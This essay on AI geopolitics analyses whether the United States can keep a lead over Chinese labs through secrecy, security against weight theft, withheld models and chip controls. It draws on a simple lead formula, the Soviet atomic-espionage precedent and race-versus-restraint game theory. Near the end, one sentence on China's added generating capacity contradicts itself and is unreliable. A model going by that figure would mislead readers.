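Model weights are a problem for this view, because a thief could use a stolen model for AI research without owning the chips that trained it. Still, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many copies. If the advantage comes from running very large numbers of automated researchers, a shortage of chips would limit what the thief gains.

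### Knowledge that doesn't stay put

Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that moving ahead often helps the followers. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to take the lead in generative AI. When OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning models worked, competitors shifted to building them, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Information has also flowed from China to the United States. After R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

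Arbel and Tokson themselves offer two counterexamples. Countries have kept decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Both depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can write down, but AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and people changing employers.

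DeepSeek had started on the method behind R1 before o1 appeared, so R1 is better evidence that China has capable researchers than that American releases speed them up. The broader argument also fits the record poorly. If every advance leaked at once, the gap should have closed, but since 2023 it has averaged about seven months. A leader can lose each secret within months and stay ahead by finding new ones.

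One of the exceptions, lithography, also weakens the conclusion, because China cannot match the machines that make the chips frontier models need. Arbel and Tokson more or less accept this, since they think a sustainable lead may come from chip design, lithography, data centres and power. They reject the idea that keeping secrets, or a sprint by American labs, would produce one.

### The quickest route

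A simple model makes it easier to compare these views. Suppose an American lab finishes a new model in month 0. A Chinese lab would need 12 months to match it by its own work, four months from the day of release if it distils the model, and one month from the day a thief copies the weights. If the American lab releases the model in month r and a thief takes the weights in month s, the lead in months is

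L = min(12, r + 4, s + 1)

The lead lasts only as long as the quickest route that is open. All of these numbers are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Own work | Distillation | Theft | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 12 | 4 | – | 4 months |
| Release after six months | 12 | 10 | – | 10 months |
| No release | 12 | – | – | 12 months |
| Release at once, theft in month 2 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 months |
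| No release, theft in month 2 | 12 | – | 3 | 3 months |

Withholding the model triples the lead, from four months to 12, because outsiders can distil only a model they can query. Delaying its release beyond eight months adds nothing to the lead, since by then the rival can catch up faster through its own work. Theft cancels the whole gain. It shortens the lead by one month if the lab has already released the model and by nine months if it has not, so a lab that withholds its best model gives spies a much stronger reason to steal it.

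In this model, a defence can work without protecting the lead. Suppose a departing researcher's knowledge would cut the rival's own work from 12 months to nine. Stopping her from passing it on protects three months of the lead on a withheld model, but none on a model that the rival can distil in four months. The same applies to chip controls that lengthen only the rival's own work, though in practice such controls would slow the other routes too.

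Each lead in the table applies to a single model. A company that keeps finishing better models stays about L months ahead of its rival. If it stops, the rival catches up in about L months, and several of the plans would have the leader stop at the most dangerous moment.

In practice, rivals also combine routes. In the published experiments, distillation alone rarely brought the student model up to its teacher's level, so it may shorten a rival's own work rather than replace it. If distillation cut that work from 12 months to eight, the US lead on a released model would be eight months. Testers in 2026 measured lags of about four to eight months, so their results can't show whether distillation shortens the work or replaces it.

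### What happens to a withheld model

There is a little evidence about the distillation route. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the campaigns by seven Chinese labs had all targeted models on general sale, and that it had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. The model predicts this, but the confirmation is weak because the labs' usual suppliers can't sell access they don't have, and Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed.

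The same report describes how Zhipu tried to obtain the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best model on general sale, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against dangerous hacking requests spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A provider can thus withhold one skill while selling the rest, but the release date in the formula is the earliest date on which any American company sells a model with comparable skills.

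### The price of a lockdown

Strict security slows research. If it makes a lab 10 percent slower for three years, the lab loses 3.6 months of progress. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to tighten security years before the critical model existed, so they would lose this time in advance.

With the numbers in the table, securing a withheld model raises the lead from three months to 12 if theft is otherwise certain. That gain would justify three years of preparation if the work slowed research by less than 25 percent. If the chance of theft were 40 percent, the expected gain would shrink to 3.6 months and the break-even slowdown to 10 percent. For a model that the lab sells at once, even certain theft shortens the lead by only one month, slightly less than the time lost to a 3 percent slowdown. On this measure, heavy security makes sense mainly for labs that keep their best models to themselves. A lab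 might still want it for other reasons, such as keeping weights from criminals.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that isolated networks and intense surveillance could deter the best researchers from joining a project. A rule that shut out people with ties to China would do even more harm. Katzke and Futerman also point out that a project concentrated at a few secure sites is easier to destroy in a single attack.

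Withholding a model also reduces a lab's revenue, and therefore the compute it can buy. By the same formula, a lab that lost a fifth of its compute this way would lose about two months of its lead, compared with the eight months that withholding gains in the table. But investors who expect sales might cut their funding by much more than a fifth.

Arbel and Tokson think that pressure to move fast also makes adequate security less likely, because a company in a hurry puts off anything that slows it down. A government that tells its labs both to hurry and to tighten security is making conflicting demands.

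### Stalin's bomb

The United States has tried to secure a technological lead before. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb, and he was not the only source. Katzke and Futerman cite the leak as evidence that perfect security is impossible.

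Estimates of the time that atomic espionage saved the Soviet Union mostly fall between one and three years. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. In September 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, which fits his view. Other historians think the spies saved less time, because the Soviet programme had to wait for uranium regardless of what it knew about the design.

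If Holloway is right, the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and would have lasted about six without espionage. Espionage shortened the lead by perhaps a third, and Soviet work ended most of the rest. The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown that the weapon worked, and within days the American government published a general account of its methods.

The United States also tried an equivalent of chip controls on the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore for the United States and Britain, and he expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed that a determined country could do it by itself in about five. Soviet engineers used poorer ore from Central Asia and mines in occupied East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The shortage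 slowed them, but for much less time than Groves had hoped.

The comparison breaks down in several places, and not all of them favour the same side:

- A stolen bomb design was useless until the Soviet Union had built reactors and made plutonium, which took years. Stolen weights would work as soon as the thief had chips to run them on, so a single theft could remove much more than a third of an AI lead.
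- Nobody could buy an atomic bomb's answers by the million. Distillation has no counterpart in the 1940s.
- The Soviet Union ended the monopoly by matching a four-year-old design, since even a few bombs changed what the United States could threaten. A Chinese lab that matches a year-old AI model is still behind, unless that model already gives it whatever it needs.

The four years of nuclear monopoly also show how little a lead may achieve. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, under a plan that let it keep its own bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union refused. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, write that the monopoly gave the United States unparalleled influence, and that the arms race afterwards brought the country closer to destruction than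 ever before. Supporters of the entente strategy expect a rival to accept a similar bargain. They could answer that the United States had few bombs in 1946 and that AI would give it a much broader superiority. But the precedent counts against assuming that a rival will settle once it sees that it is behind.

### Would a secured lead be safe?

Katzke and Futerman's main objection applies even if a lockdown works. They start from the racers' assumptions that superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly everything, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that if China can spy on the American project, it will keep pace and the lead will disappear. If it can't, it will face a threat to its survival and may attack the data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds, because it has no other way to respond.

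On this reasoning, some leakage makes the world more stable, because a rival that expects to keep up has less reason to strike. Securing the lead would therefore make peace harder to keep. The danger is much smaller if a lead brings only commercial benefits and somewhat better weapons, since that would not justify a war. But such a lead would not support a decisive settlement either.

Supporters of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best people at all mental tasks, can reply that the rival will race whatever the United States does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Critics such as Katzke and Futerman think the game is actually a trust dilemma, in which holding back is best if the other side holds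 back too. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to one country.

| Game | Both hold back | Both race | It races alone | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a country that thinks the other will hold back with probability q expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better if q is above about 11 percent. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50 percent, and an American president with no way to check on China might well not be that confident. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of q. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into such numbers beyond their order. Which game applies depends mainly on whether a country that wins alone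 is better off than one that never raced. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is not, because the winner might lose control of the system, start a war or concentrate so much power at home that its democracy fails.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the United States might lose the race. They want the country to put safety first, on its own and together with China, which in their view does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence.

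Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has made that last point most fully. In The Wire China in 2025, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and that the leadership wants AI mainly for economic development. They say the race is between American companies, which cite China as a reason for the government to support them and not regulate them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors on a longer study, uses Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "dangerous fiction" for the idea of a race to decisive advantage. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

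The evidence about Beijing's plans is fairly good. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, its latest five-year plan only promises to explore paths to it, and the government has not gathered the country's compute into one project. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, and their labs have stayed within months of the American ones without such a project. So if the Chinese race to AGI is a fiction, that is truer of the state than of the labs. A government that isn't racing is less likely to make stealing weights a top priority, which would make an American lead easier to keep, but an American plan to gain a decisive advantage would probably change its priorities.

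### The four premises, one at a time

The United States could have secured a lead over China only if it had one, the lead was longer than the time needed for the task it was meant to allow, leakage didn't erase it in that time, and China couldn't close it through its own work.

The United States leads, at least in models on sale, as almost every independent test has found. Its lead is less clear in the use of AI, where China has concentrated its effort, and in the market, where Arbel and Tokson note that customers care about cost, speed and reliability as well as intelligence.

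A lead of four to eight months is too short for most of the tasks that people have set for it. It is far less than Aschenbrenner's two years and less than the one to two years that Amodei hoped to gain. It would be long enough for a pause of a few months to examine one dangerous model. The entente strategy doesn't specify how long a lead it requires, but four years of atomic monopoly weren't enough for the United States to win a settlement.

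Distillation and the movement of researchers have gone on for years without eliminating the US lead, although they may have stopped it from growing. Theft of model weights is a greater threat, because one success at the wrong time could remove most of the lead. Security experts are still designing the defences that might stop a determined state from stealing them.

Chinese labs have not closed the gap through their own work, but they have been short of chips and American labs have kept advancing. If the American labs stopped, Chinese labs would catch up on their own after a period equal to the lead, unless they slowed down too. Stricter chip controls could delay this, but delaying it by years would require far deeper cuts in Chinese compute than the controls have achieved.

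### When a month counts for more

A lead of months might matter much more if AI speeds up AI research. If China stays six months behind, at today's pace it lacks six months of progress. In *AI 2027*, the stolen model roughly triples the speed of algorithmic progress, so the same six-month gap would equal about a year and a half of progress at today's pace. If Aschenbrenner is right that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress into a year, the gap would equal five years.

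The number of months separating the two countries could also grow. With fewer chips, a Chinese lab that reached the same point six months later would run fewer automated researchers, so its research would speed up less. Amodei argued in 2025 that a temporary lead might become a lasting one in this way. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the outcome depends on the difference in capability, so reaching superintelligence a week early would not be decisive by itself, and a China that stayed nearly as capable throughout would be unlikely to lose its independence.

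If AI progress speeds up, the damage from a theft grows by the same factor. At ten times the normal speed, a thief who got the weights running within a month would be ten months of ordinary progress behind, instead of five years without the theft. The lab would have strong reasons to keep such a model off the market, which would rule out distillation and leave theft as the quickest way to catch up. The lab would also have less time to act on a leak. Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's copying, and at that speed the same delay would cover more than 15 years of ordinary progress.

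Arbel and Tokson doubt that acceleration would go so far. Returns to research usually diminish, and they expect chips, factories and electricity to become the limits, where China may have an advantage. China added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of the US total, and not more than the entire US grid has, as they write. Even so, if electricity became the limit within a few years, a lead based on research speed could shrink again, and the months before then would matter most.
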